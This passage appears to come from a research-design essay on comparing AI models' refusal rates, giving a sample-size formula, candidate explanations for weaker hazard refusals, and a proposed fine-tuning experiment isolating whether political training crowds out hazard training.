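n ≈ 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the refusal rate and d is the smallest gap worth detecting. For a gap of 10 percentage points, n is about 392. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the customary 5 percent significance level. Comparing one model's gap with another's takes about twice as many requests. More requests can't make up for too few developers, though, so the study should include as many companies as possible, large and small.

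Each explanation would leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Missing outer filters | hazard refusals improve sharply on the developer's service |
| Small budgets | small developers do badly in every country |
| Test language | the contrast shrinks when both sets use the same language |
| Crowding out | more political training weakens hazard refusals when resources stay the same |

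Testing finished models can't isolate the effect of crowding out, because nobody outside the company controls its resources. Researchers could isolate it by training several copies of one open base model on 2,000 examples each.

| Version | Hazard examples | Political examples | Neutral examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| C | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

If B refused fewer hazardous requests than A, political training would be interfering with hazard training. If A and B did equally well but C did worse, the harm would come from replacing hazard examples with political ones. The researchers would have to train each version several times, since chance affects the outcome.

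Even this experiment couldn't show whether real companies make the sacrifice in version C. To find out, researchers would need a developer's records of the hours its staff spent on political testing and on hazard testing, ideally from before and after the national standard took effect in November 2025.
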